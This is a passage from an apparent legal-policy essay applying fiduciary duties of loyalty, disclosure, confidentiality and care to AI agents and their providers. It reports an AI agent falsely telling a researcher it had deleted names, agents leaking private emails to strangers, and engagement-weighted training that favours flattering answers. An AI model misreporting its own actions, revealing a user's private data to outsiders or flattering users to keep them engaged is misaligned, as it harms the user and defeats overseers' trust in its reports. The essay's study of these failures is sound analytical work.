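where U is how much the answer benefits the user, E is how likely it is to keep her chatting, and λ is the weight that the developer gives to keeping her. She asks whether to leave her job and open a café. One answer points out that her savings would last four months (U = 8, E = 2). Another praises the plan and offers to design the menu (U = 6, E = 7). The honest answer scores higher as long as λ is below 0.4. At λ = 0.5 the flattering one wins, by 9.5 to 9.

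Eliminating the conflict means setting λ to zero. To neutralise it, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement figures from those that design the user experience, having training independently reviewed, recording why the company made each decision, and naming the people who answer for it. If the company cannot separate E from the rest of its training, it has to stop training that way.

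Setting λ to zero may not be enough, because the developer cannot observe U. It usually estimates benefit from people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so its estimate of U for the menu answer may be too high. Lange regards reliance on satisfaction ratings as at first a matter of care. It becomes disloyal when the developer knows that the ratings mislead and doesn't fix them because doing so would reduce engagement.

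At λ = 0.3 the user gets the honest answer. Langbein, who would let a conflicted trustee prove that a deal served the beneficiary, might therefore find no breach of duty. Lange would find one, because he holds that a decision made on a conflicted basis is wrong whatever its result. Yet he also says that loyalty forbids acting on commercial factors only where doing so "exclusively trades user interests against developer interests", and a small λ might pass that test. These two statements conflict for nearly every commercial assistant, since few companies ignore retention. Lange's stricter first statement is closer to trust law, but trust law also lets an informed beneficiary consent, and his three steps do not include consent.

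Erickson, who writes about the design of conversational systems, would accept a weaker standard. He would keep engagement as a goal but rank it below the user's interests. He would require an assistant with a conflict of interest to disclose the conflict, remove it or decline to answer. For example, an assistant whose owner takes money from payday lenders would have to say so before advising on a small-business loan.

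### Four obligations in a statute

The Stanford brief puts the duty on developers and deployers. It doubts that the common law will impose loyalty on them, since agency requires the principal to control the agent directly, and so it asks Congress to act. The model is ERISA, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe the duty only while its agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and only within that task, beginning with regulated fields such as health care and finance. The four obligations are these:

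1. **Disclose** commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. **Do not steer** users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. **Use the data** from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to anything else, including advertising and model training.
4. **Ask first** before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

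The third is the strictest, and it would cover how ChatGPT now selects ads if the law applied to general assistants. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule that a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information is in breach even if the client loses nothing. The second is looser than the no-conflict rule. It would let a travel agent book an affiliated hotel if the price and quality matched the alternatives, so someone would still have to judge each result, which brings difficulties of proof. The brief acknowledges that the first has limits, since users can do little with a disclosure if they never see the options the agent rejected.

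Few users will sue over small losses, so Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, even ones as minor as a costly booking at a partner hotel. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which was still a discussion draft in August, would have agent providers register with the same agency.

### Why an earlier proposal failed

A similar debate about online platforms began more than a decade ago, when Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating them as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people whose data they hold. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a platform's directors already owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whose profits depend on exploiting users' data and attention. They also found the proposed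 duties too vague to establish what a platform would have to change, and feared that a comforting label would replace stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting their business models.

The shareholder objection is weaker in law than it looks. A bank that acts as trustee also has shareholders, and its directors serve them by running the bank within the law, which includes its duties to beneficiaries. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about health care and finance, where duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. The objection is much stronger as a point about incentives. A bank can give up self-dealing and still earn its fee, but a service funded by advertising may have no other income. A strict duty of loyalty would then forbid the business, while a duty mild enough to permit it might change very little. OpenAI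 earns money from fees as well as ads, and its ad-free subscriptions show that a provider can remove this conflict for users who pay.

The vagueness of a duty of loyalty is less of a problem for AI agents than for platforms. Most people can tell which of two similar flights to Mumbai a loyal agent would book, but it is unclear which order of posts in a news feed would be loyal. Lange limits his account to sustained use of company-hosted assistants and offers it as a complement to competition policy.

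Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI differs enough from platforms for fiduciary law to apply. On his account, the earlier proposal to treat platforms as fiduciaries failed because platforms lack a defined purpose, real delegation by users, and vulnerability based on trust, all of which fiduciary law has always required. He argues that companies now cultivate all three by marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. Whether a duty arises would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. The company that deployed the system would owe the duty within the role the system took on, and could not disclaim it in its terms of service.

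Marks thinks that courts can begin without new legislation. This need not contradict the Stanford brief, because the two rely on different doctrines. The brief relies on agency, which requires the principal to have control. Marks relies on the courts' practice of finding fiduciary relationships on the facts of particular cases, as they sometimes have between friends or business associates, and this does not require either party to control the other.

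Marks's test works best for a product sold as a travel agent or a financial adviser. A general assistant that gives both recipes and mortgage advice has no more defined purpose than a platform does, so a court would have to decide when the duty began. Marks would also bar kickbacks, which would clearly include a hotel's commission on a booking. It is less clear that the bar would cover a lender's payment for ad space beside mortgage advice, and OpenAI now sells that kind of space in ChatGPT in 89 countries.

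## What the agent must tell its principal and keep from others

A travel provider that owed its users a duty of loyalty could keep a hotel's commission only if the user was told about the payment and agreed to it. Fiduciary law requires an agent to tell his principal facts that matter to her, and forbids him to use or reveal her confidential information for anyone else's purposes. An AI agent constantly handles both kinds of information, because it reads a user's messages and then talks to the hotels, shops and landlords she deals with.

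### Facts the principal would want

Section 8.11 of the Restatement of Agency requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts he knows, or should know, if he has reason to think the principal would want them or if they are material to his duties. The principal can tell him which facts she does not want. He also does not have to share a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

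An agent who is following instructions still has this duty. In *Holmes v. Cathcart* (Minnesota, 1903), the court explained that an agent told to sell on fixed terms who learns he could get better ones must tell the principal so that she can reconsider. The AI agent that renewed a $45 phone contract without mentioning the $30 plan it had found would fail this test, even though the user asked only for a renewal.

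An agent who makes a disloyal gain often hides it by staying silent. DeMott tells how the law professor Warren Seavey bought a house in Nebraska in 1926. He unknowingly offered $500 more than the lowest price the seller had told the estate agent she would take. The estate agent accepted the offer and pocketed the $500. If he was working for the seller, he could keep the money only by not telling her what Seavey had offered.

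It can be hard to say which facts are material. In *Goldberg Realty Group v. Weinstein*, a Maine case, the trial judge thought the information a broker had withheld from his client was immaterial, but the appeal court disagreed and found a breach.

### When to interrupt

An AI agent that passed on every fact would be useless to someone who had delegated two hundred small decisions. The law leaves some room here, since section 8.11 asks only for reasonable effort and the California Civil Code, in section 2020, asks an agent to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of what he does. A developer could compare the expected cost to the user of each course:

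- staying silent costs pL
- reporting afterwards costs r + pu
- asking first costs a

Here p is the chance that the user would choose differently if she knew the fact, L is her loss if the agent wrongly goes ahead, and u is her loss if she finds out afterwards and undoes the action. The nuisance of an interruption is a, and the smaller nuisance of reading a line in a report is r. The table uses invented figures, with a at $2 and r at 25 cents.

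| Decision | p | L | u | Silent | Report | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 14 or row 15 on a short flight | 2% | $5 | $5 | **$0.10** | $0.35 | $2 |
| A refundable room, nearer but dearer | 30% | $15 | $1 | $4.50 | **$0.55** | $2 |
| A non-refundable flight from another airport | 10% | $600 | $600 | $60 | $60.25 | **$2** |

A provider that earns money when purchases go through has a reason to set p too low. An auditor can check the provider's figure by giving a sample of users the missing fact and counting how many change their minds.

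An agent must disclose a conflict of interest before the conflicted act, because the principal has to consent in advance. If the agent has exceeded its authority, it must also tell the user what her rights are. DeMott cites a case in which a broker had bought investments without permission and had a duty to tell the client that she could reject them. An AI agent that bought a yearly subscription when the user had asked for a monthly one would likewise have to tell her that she could refuse it.

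### Why clicking "I agree" is not enough

Under section 8.06, a principal's consent to a conflict must be informed and specific. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, stresses that the principal must also have actually consented. An agent cannot defend himself by showing that she, or a reasonable person, would have agreed if asked.

The Restatement uses the example of a jockey to show why an agent must disclose outside payments. A racehorse owner hires the jockey for $500, and a gambler secretly promises him $5,000 if the horse wins. The jockey breaches his duty by taking the money, even though the owner also wants to win, because he may now ride the horse so hard that it cannot run well in its next race. If he had told the owner about the promise, she could have decided whether that risk was worth taking.

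A clause in an AI provider's terms of service stating that it "may receive compensation from partners" doesn't give the user enough to weigh, because it leaves out the payer, the amount and the kind of purchase. A more exact clause might work for routine payments. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), consent can cover a "predictable type of transaction", so a user told at sign-up that hotels pay the provider 10% of the room price could probably consent to hotel commissions, but that consent would not cover payments from payday lenders. DeMott compares this to the law of assault, where agreeing to a fist fight is not agreeing to have a finger bitten off.

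Terms of service can do more damage by narrowing the agent's job. DeMott distinguishes consent to a breach of loyalty from an agreement about what the agent has undertaken to do. An agreement of the second kind can bind the principal even if the other side withheld material facts, and the duty of loyalty does not cover conduct outside the job. Customers of Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service bid for hotel rooms without knowing that Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and that it kept the difference on top of its disclosed fee. They sued it as a disloyal travel agent and lost because the court found that it was not their agent. An AI provider could try to avoid the duty in the same way, by describing its product as a search tool that acts for nobody. Courts don't treat the parties' label as conclusive, but a user who must argue that the provider is her agent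 before she can complain of a commission is in a weak position. The AI AGENT Act's duties, which users could not waive, may be partly an answer to this problem.

### Conflict notices and what people do with them

Erickson suggests that a conversational agent could put a conflict notice at the top of its message, and should do so whenever a reasonable person would think the agent was compromised. The California Department of Real Estate expects human brokers to also "explain" and "counsel" about what they disclose. For a hotel booking, a usable notice might read: "We earn $18 if you book the Harbour at $180. The Linden costs $165, has similar reviews and pays us nothing. Which would you like?" The user learns the size of the payment, what triggers it and what she could have instead before she books.

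Even a good notice of a conflict of interest may backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins and paid them more for accuracy. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers who could examine the jars closely sent them suggested values. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was high. Only some of the estimators with a conflicted adviser learned about the conflict.

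In an experiment by Cain and his co-authors, advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher values than other advisers did, and they went higher still when the estimators knew about the conflict. Those estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they did worse than estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 and the estimator takes off only another $2, her estimate ends up $2 higher than it would have been without disclosure. Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

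The three reported the same pattern in further experiments in 2011. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice they trust less, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. But disclosure does not always cause harm. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down.

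Unlike these human advisers, a language model has no conscience for a notice to ease, but it could still learn to exaggerate. If a company trains its agent to increase sales and the notice reduces them, training will favour wording that restores them. A developer can check for this by running the same requests with and without the notice and comparing how the agent describes the sponsored product. The later experiments also suggest that the app should display the notice separately from the agent's advice and let the user cancel afterwards.

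### Can an agent disclose what it cannot observe?

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfil the duty to inform, because doing so requires reliable access to their own state. A model's written reasoning often leaves out what drove its answer, as the hint experiments showed, and models tend to overstate their confidence when they put it into words. Cheong and colleagues also describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from its memory file but not from the current session. Agents also cannot forecast their costs. The number of tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) can vary thirtyfold between runs of the same model on the same coding task, and models underestimate it beforehand.

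This is strong evidence about models, but it is less relevant to the duty, which would fall on the provider. A search of the session would have found the names, so the provider should have had software check the deletion before the agent announced it. If past runs of a task cost between 40 cents and $12, the provider can quote that range and have the agent stop and ask at $5. It can also measure how often a certain kind of booking goes wrong and give the user that rate, which would be more informative than the agent's own statement of confidence.

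Human agents can't observe everything about themselves either. The jockey has to disclose the $5,000 payment, which he can easily do, even if he doesn't know whether it changed how he rode. Similarly, a provider knows which hotels pay it, even if nobody can say how the payments affected a particular recommendation. Cheong and colleagues' claim holds for preferences that training instilled by accident and nobody has noticed. Section 8.11 covers facts an agent should know, so the provider would have to run reasonable tests for such preferences, but it cannot disclose one that the tests miss.

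### What the agent must keep to itself

Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for his own purposes or a third party's. Using the information is a breach even if the agent tells no one, and the section does not mention loss to the principal. The information need not be especially valuable. In a Delaware case that Potter Anderson's *Triton Constr. Co., Inc. v. E. Shore Elec. Servs., Inc* (2009) summarises, a man breached his duty of loyalty by using what he had learned at his principal's weekly meetings to benefit himself and another contractor, although none of it was a trade secret. If an AI agent's provider owed this duty to a renter, it could not use her stated budget to choose which ads to show her, even if no advertiser saw the figure.

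AI agents also disclose information to outsiders. Cheong and colleagues describe work by Natalie Shapira and co-authors (2026) in which agents released private emails, some containing bank details and medical records, to people who did not own the account. In another case, an agent recognised that it should consult the owner before complying with a stranger's request, but complied anyway. An English court following *Mothew* would probably treat an honest mistake of this kind as carelessness, so the user would have to prove her loss.

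The duties to tell and to keep quiet can conflict when one agent serves both sides. In *Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood* (2005), which DeMott discusses, a firm of solicitors acted for both a property developer and the man buying his site. The firm had lent the buyer his deposit and knew that he had recently left prison after a fraud conviction, but it told the developer neither fact. Hiding the conviction breached the firm's duty to the developer, but revealing it would have breached its duty to the buyer, so it should not have acted for both.

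An AI provider could face a conflict of interest in every popular market, because rival buyers may use the same product. New York's highest court considered a similar conflict among human agents in *Rivkin v Century 21* (2008). It held that two agents from one brokerage may bid for the same home on behalf of different clients, but a single agent may not do so unless he tells both clients and both consent, since he cannot get the best price for each. Two sessions of the same AI model that share no information resemble the two agents. If the sessions share a memory, the provider is more like the single agent and would need both users' consent.

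### Training agents to be discreet

A model trained to be helpful and honest will tend to answer a seller who asks how flexible the buyer's budget is. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in a rental negotiation GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and her lease constraints. The paper defines two failures. Exploitable information leakage occurs when an outsider can infer the principal's private information from the agent's replies and use it against her. Manipulative information uptake occurs when the agent bases a decision on material an outsider supplies, such as a fabricated endorsement, instead of the evidence the principal authorised.

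They score leakage as

L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the severity of secret i, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how far an outsider could recover it from the reply, from 0 to 1. Suppose a renter's secrets are her maximum rent (severity 3), the date she must move out (2) and her fondness for the garden (1). A reply that reveals only the maximum rent scores 3/6, or 0.5.

For each situation, the model in training writes several replies. A second model plays the outsider and lists the private facts it can infer from each reply. A third scores the leakage (L) and how far the reply advanced the task (U, from 0 to 1). Training favours the replies with the highest U − 0.5L. In the manipulation training, the model reads planted material and then chooses between fixed options. Its reward is highest when it makes the choice the clean evidence supports and cites that evidence.

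| Model | Leakage | Leakage after training | Correct decisions | Correct decisions after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | not trained | 84% | not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | not trained | 88% | not trained |

Leakage fell by 31 percentage points for Llama and 44 for Marin, the two models with 8 billion parameters. Both also made more progress on their tasks, so they had not stopped answering. When prompted to think about loyalty first, Llama leaked half as much, but Marin's leakage did not change. Most of the remaining leaks came from agents that answered a legitimate question and then added a fact nobody had asked for.

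The reward lets the agent trade confidentiality for task completion, a choice that fiduciary law would leave to the principal. A reply that completes the task but reveals the renter's maximum rent scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while one that reveals nothing and makes a little progress scores 0.33. Training therefore pushes the agent toward the first reply. Some renters would also prefer it, but section 8.06 would require the agent to ask them.

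The cases were also artificial. The simulated outsider did not learn during training, although most of the improvement remained against a different one. The simulated outsider also had no prior information about the principal, whereas a landlord can look an applicant up online. Huang and colleagues excluded facts that the law requires people to disclose, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application, so their results don't show whether a discreet agent would reveal them. They checked whether the models had learned to lie instead, and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, with similar rates before and after training.

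This training limits what a landlord learns from the agent, but not what the provider does with the same information. It may not help in cases like Shapira's either, because an agent that mistakes a stranger for its user has no reason to keep the user's secrets from the stranger.

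## Care judged by process, and the business judgment rule

An AI agent that takes no commissions and keeps its user's secrets can still hire a roofer who leaves her roof worse than before. The duty of care covers that kind of failure. Under section 8.08 of the Restatement of Agency, an agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include any special skill the agent has, and an agent who claims a skill must meet the standard of people who have it. A neighbour who offers to find a roofer must do it about as well as a sensible neighbour would, while someone who advertises himself as a building surveyor must do it as well as a surveyor would. Lumen Learning's textbook uses an older version of the rule, which measured the agent against the usual standard "in the locality" for that kind of work.

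A bad result does not prove carelessness, since a careful surveyor sometimes recommends a roofer who does poor work. But a court hearing the client's claim will decide for itself whether the choice was reasonable. Company directors get far more latitude. Rhee (2025), in *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, observes that the duty of care is broadest in agency law and narrows in the law of partnerships and other noncorporate firms. In company law, directors with no personal stake in a decision are rarely held liable for making it badly. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a free teaching text, describes a New York case in which the court did not hold American Express's directors liable for passing up a tax benefit worth about $80 million in today's money, though they had no convincing reason for doing so.

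### The conditions for deference

Courts reach such results through the business judgment rule, which American lawyers usually take from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). A parking company had given Leo Fink, who was 75 and owned 47% of its shares, a contract that paid him $150,000 a year whether or not he could work. A shareholder sued the directors without first asking the board to act. The court held that he had not alleged enough to skip that step, but it let him try again. It presumed that directors act on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they are serving the company, and it put the burden of showing otherwise on the challenger. The presumption rests on four conditions.

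1. The directors made a real decision. A deliberate choice to do nothing counts, but a matter they never considered does not.
2. They had no personal interest in it. They were not on both sides of the deal and expected no private benefit from it.
3. They informed themselves beforehand of all the material information reasonably available. They fail this condition only through gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary lapse.
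4. They acted in good faith, honestly believing that the decision was best for the company.

When all four conditions hold, a court will ask at most whether the decision had any rational business purpose, and almost every decision does. Otherwise, the consequences depend on which condition fails. If most of the board had a conflict, the directors may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair, as Signal had to in *Weinberger*. If they never made a decision, the court turns to their duty of oversight. If they were uninformed, they can owe damages for a deal even if nobody accuses them of dishonesty.

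*The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* compares two ways courts have described the rule. On one view, it raises the bar for liability from negligence to gross negligence or recklessness. On the other, the abstention view, judges do not review the merits of a decision unless one of the rule's conditions is missing. Suppose an AI agent gathers five quotes, checks every licence and then hires the roofer with the worst reviews at the highest price. A reviewer who strictly followed the abstention view could not fault that choice, so that view is a poor model for judging software.

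### How Trans Union's directors lost the protection

The leading case on uninformed directors is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar leasing company Trans Union and was close to retirement, proposed a sale at $55 a share to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist. He based the price on what a buyer could finance largely from Trans Union's own cash flow, not on what the company was worth. Pritzker agreed and wanted an answer within three days.

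Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday, 20 September 1980, without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. No director had seen the merger agreement, and he had not read it. The finance chief told the board that $55 was at "the beginning of the range" of fair prices, and the directors did not ask him why. After about two hours they approved the sale of the company, which the offer valued at $690 million. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

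Nobody alleged fraud or self-dealing, so the case turned on whether the directors had informed themselves. The court found them grossly negligent and rejected their main defences:

- They pointed to the premium, since $55 was about 45% above the market price of $38. But the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued the company, so the comparison told them little.
- They relied on their experience. Four of the five outside directors were chief executives and the fifth had been dean of a business school. That did not replace finding out about this particular deal.
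- They cited what they learned over the next four months, while the company looked for other bidders. The court judged the September decision only on the information reasonably available in September, and found that the later steps did not repair it.
- Delaware law lets directors rely on reports from their officers. The court required "good faith, not blind, reliance" on a report that addresses the question before the board, and the finance chief had studied only whether a buyer could fund the purchase.

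The court did not require an outside valuation. The directors could have asked their own finance department for a proper study in the 36 hours left before Pritzker's deadline.

The decision alarmed company boards. According to Open Casebook, it is the only case in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay damages for lack of care. Insurance for directors became much more expensive, and Delaware's legislature let companies waive these damages in their charters, which most now do. Even without a waiver, a Delaware court would probably not hold directors liable on those facts today. In 2005, after a 37-day trial over the Walt Disney Company's hiring and dismissal of its president, Michael Ovitz, the Court of Chancery ruled for the directors on every count. Mondaq's *The Disney Decision* (2005) quotes the court's view that the board had fallen "significantly short" of best practice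 but that the business judgment rule still protected it.

This leniency does not make poor preparation acceptable. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* separates the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards. A developer should train an AI agent to meet the standard of conduct. Training it only to avoid gross negligence would produce an agent that, like the Disney board, prepares poorly but is not grossly negligent.

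### Why courts hold back

*Joy v. North*, a federal appeal decided in 1982, contains the best-known explanation of the business judgment rule. According to Quimbee's *Joy v. North*, a bank called Citytrust had lent more than $2.5 million to one developer for an office building, sometimes without security or above federal limits, and the project failed. Judge Winter reasoned that a trial years later is a poor way to evaluate a business decision. Managers often have to act quickly on incomplete information, and a sensible choice can look like a wild guess to someone who knows how it ended. He also thought that shareholders want managers to take risks, because larger profits usually come with larger risks, and that shareholders can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. The rule did not cover a decision so bad that the company could only lose by it, and the court let the suit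 over the Citytrust loans continue.

The argument from hindsight applies fully to AI agents, but the argument from risk mostly does not. A shareholder with money in fifty companies can welcome a gamble by one of them, while a homeowner with one house can't spread the risk that way. (A trustee's investments are an exception, because courts judge those risks across the whole portfolio.) Reviewers should therefore judge an AI agent's decision by what the agent could have known at the time, as the Delaware court did, but apply agency law's ordinary standard of care instead of gross negligence.

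The rule also doesn't cover failures that nobody decided on. Open Casebook's *Stone v. Ritter* traces directors' oversight duties to this gap. Under *Caremark* (1996), directors are liable if they set up no system for reporting problems, or set one up and fail to monitor it. Such claims rarely succeed, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed against directors of a food company who had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. An AI provider whose agent hires thousands of roofers a month could fail in the same way if it collected no reports of botched jobs, even if each hiring looked reasonable.

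### Directors who rely on AI

Most legal writing on care and AI concerns a different problem, which is how directors should behave when software informs their decisions. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age*, argue that courts defer to directors because directors make the decisions themselves. That reason weakens if a system they cannot question does most of the judging. Montagnani and Passador would keep the deference where AI informs human judgment, but not where it replaces it. They expect directors to understand enough to ask useful questions and to know who could answer them, but not to read code.

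Montagnani and Passador imagine a company whose software, trained on past performance, gradually moves staff away from rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased. Months later a parliamentary inquiry finds a pattern of exclusion, and the directors cannot reconstruct who set the system's parameters or why. They had relied on the software much as the Trans Union board relied on Van Gorkom. Montagnani and Passador add that as AI becomes standard in risk analysis, a board that refuses to use it might also be careless. They base these forecasts largely on cases about human advisers, such as one in which a Delaware court faulted directors for not questioning bankers who had conflicts of interest.

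Suppose a property manager uses an AI agent to hire roofers for her clients' buildings. Montagnani and Passador's approach would test whether she was sensible to rely on it, for example whether she looked at its record and checked a sample of its choices. She could pass that test even if the agent skipped the licence check on one building, and that building's owner would want the agent's own decision examined. A homeowner who uses the agent for her own house owes nobody a duty to supervise it, so in her case only the agent's decision can be examined.

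### Reviewing one decision

Suppose the homeowner asks an AI agent to have her roof replaced, and quotes in her area run from $8,000 to $12,000. A reviewer could judge the agent's care as follows, using only the information available when the agent made its choice.

1. Establish that the agent chose the roofer, and did not simply take the first name a search returned. Find out whether any candidate pays the provider. If one does, the case belongs under loyalty.
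2. List what the agent checked, and where. Looking up a licence in the state register is a check. Reading "fully licensed" on the roofer's own website is closer to blind reliance.
3. List the options it compared, including a repair instead of a new roof. A 20% discount from a price the roofer set himself is as weak a yardstick as Trans Union's share price.
4. Compare the effort with the stakes.
5. See whether the agent asked the user before any step she could not reverse, such as paying a deposit or letting the roofer strip the old tiles.
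6. Ask whether a competent agent with the same information could reasonably have made this choice.

A court applying the business judgment rule would normally skip the last step. Here it keeps an agent from passing on thoroughness alone.

Simple arithmetic can guide the fourth step. If quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width R above a minimum A, the lowest of n quotes is on average

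A + R / (n + 1),

so the nth quote lowers the expected price by R / (n(n + 1)). For the roof, R is $4,000. The second quote saves $667 on average, the fifth $133 and the sixth $95. If each inspection costs the homeowner $100 in time and trouble, the agent should get five quotes. For a gutter repair that costs between $200 and $300, a second quote saves only about $17, so the agent should accept the first reasonable one. The formula ignores quality and assumes that everyone is quoting for the same work, and a reviewer should not fault an agent for stopping at four. But an agent that gets one quote for a roof and five for a gutter has its priorities backwards.

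### Good decisions that turn out badly

Care could instead be judged by how the roof turned out. Suppose two agents each hire a roofer for identical houses. The careful one checks licences and hires a roofer who charges $10,000 and whose work fails 5% of the time. The careless one checks nothing and hires a cheaper roofer whose work fails 30% of the time. Fixing a failed roof costs another $8,000.

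| Agent | Cost if the roof holds | Cost if it fails | Chance of failure | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $10,000 | $18,000 | 5% | $10,400 |
| Careless | $9,000 | $17,000 | 30% | $11,400 |

The careful agent saves its users $1,000 on average. But on any one pair of houses, it is cheaper only if its roof holds and the other agent's fails, which happens 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of the time. Someone who compared the agents on one job each would therefore prefer the careless one more than 70% of the time. They would need about 45 jobs from each agent to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, and with 20 jobs from each they would still rank them wrongly roughly one time in seven.

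A court considering one failed roof cannot see the agent's average results. If it judged by outcome, it would hold the careful agent's provider liable in 5% of cases and clear the careless agent's provider in 70%. The business judgment rule, as the State Bar of Michigan describes it, fits the careful agent's failures because it gives a fiduciary some protection when "a properly investigated decision" goes wrong through an honest mistake.

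A developer with records of thousands of jobs can use outcomes to find out which steps are worth requiring. If roofers whose licences the agent verified fail much less often than the rest, the licence check belongs in the procedure. A check that makes no difference to failures only adds delay. The developer can then judge a single job by whether the agent followed the procedure.

### Objections to judging an AI agent by its process

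A process review depends on the record, and an AI agent can easily write an impressive record. Trans Union's directors later claimed to have attached two conditions to the sale, but the minutes did not mention them. A language model in their place could have written a polished memorandum on both within seconds of the complaint. Even human institutions tend to start following procedure for its own sake. Mitchell (2023) argues that Delaware law came to assure directors that courts would not review their decisions if they followed certain procedures, on the theory that these procedures maximise value. Montagnani and Passador fear that AI regulation will encourage what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which checklists replace judgment.

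A provider can largely answer this objection by keeping records that the model does not write, such as the state register's reply to the licence search and the time it arrived. It can also let an auditor rerun the request repeatedly, as with the hotel commissions, but with the chosen roofer's licence changed to "expired". If the agent still picks him about as often, the licence search had little or no effect on its choice.

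The lack of a professional baseline is harder to deal with. Section 8.08 compares an agent with others in similar circumstances, and nobody has settled whether an AI agent's peers are human surveyors, sensible neighbours or other AI agents. Cheong and colleagues treat this gap as a reason why AI agents cannot owe a duty of care. If the peers are other AI agents, the standard could also be very low, because an agent that never checks licences would meet it if its rivals didn't check them either. A provider can partly fill the gap by publishing how its agent compares with human professionals on the same tasks. Its advertising can also set the standard, since the law already holds people to the skills they claim. But a provider cannot create a profession's shared standards alone. Until those exist, courts would have to ask what a reasonable person would have checked, which is workable for roofs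 but much less so for, say, choosing a cancer specialist.

Deference to directors is tolerable because they face other discipline, which no AI provider can supply. Shareholders can vote directors out or sell their shares, and a director with a bad record may not find another board seat. Courts are less deferential where these pressures are weak. The State Bar of Michigan notes that they often examine the directors of closely held companies more strictly, because shareholders there cannot easily sell. An AI agent's user has no vote, and if the agent hires a roofer without checking his licence, she has no reason to switch providers until the roof leaks.

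The provider may also have a financial reason to be careless. Open Casebook points out that directors do all the work while shareholders get most of the benefit, so even a board with no stake in a deal has a reason to do too little. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee is in the same position, because it pays for the computing for every extra search while the user keeps the saving. If a search costs 20 cents, the provider pays that for the fifth quote, which saves the homeowner $133. Having to give refunds for skipped checks would give the provider a reason to pay for the search, but only if someone finds out that the agent skipped them.

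## Risk judged across the whole portfolio, and the prudent investor rule

A review of one hiring can show whether an AI agent chose a roofer carefully. A homeowner who gives the agent a hundred errands also cares how much she could lose on all of them together. Trustees face the same question, because most trusts own many investments and some will lose money. Courts used to examine each investment separately. Under the prudent investor rule, which most American states now follow, they examine the whole portfolio.

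### From approved lists to whole portfolios

The rule goes back to *Harvard College v. Amory*, which the highest court of Massachusetts decided in 1830. A man had left money in trust for his widow, to pass after her death to Harvard and a hospital. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares fell, and the college and the hospital wanted the trustees to make up the loss. The court refused, and told trustees to observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs" and to seek lasting income and safety rather than speculate.

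Many states were stricter. Courts barred trustees from whole types of investment, such as second mortgages and new ventures, and some legislatures published "legal lists" of approved ones. In 1942 the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute that returned to the words of *Amory*, and many states copied it, but lawyers still tended to ask whether each purchase was safe in itself. This approach worked poorly under inflation. If prices rise 7% a year, a fixed $100,000 loses half its buying power in about ten years, even in the long-term bonds that trustees once thought ideal.

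Economists had meanwhile developed modern portfolio theory, which explains how risks combine. The American Law Institute adopted a rule based on this theory in May 1990 and published it in 1992 as section 227 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, now section 90. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 turned the rule into a model statute. According to Financial History (2024), trustees finally felt free to invest beyond the most conservative stocks and bonds. Massachusetts, the state that decided *Amory*, has also changed its law. The Massachusetts General Court's *Investment and management decisions* now requires courts to consider each asset "in the context of the trust portfolio".

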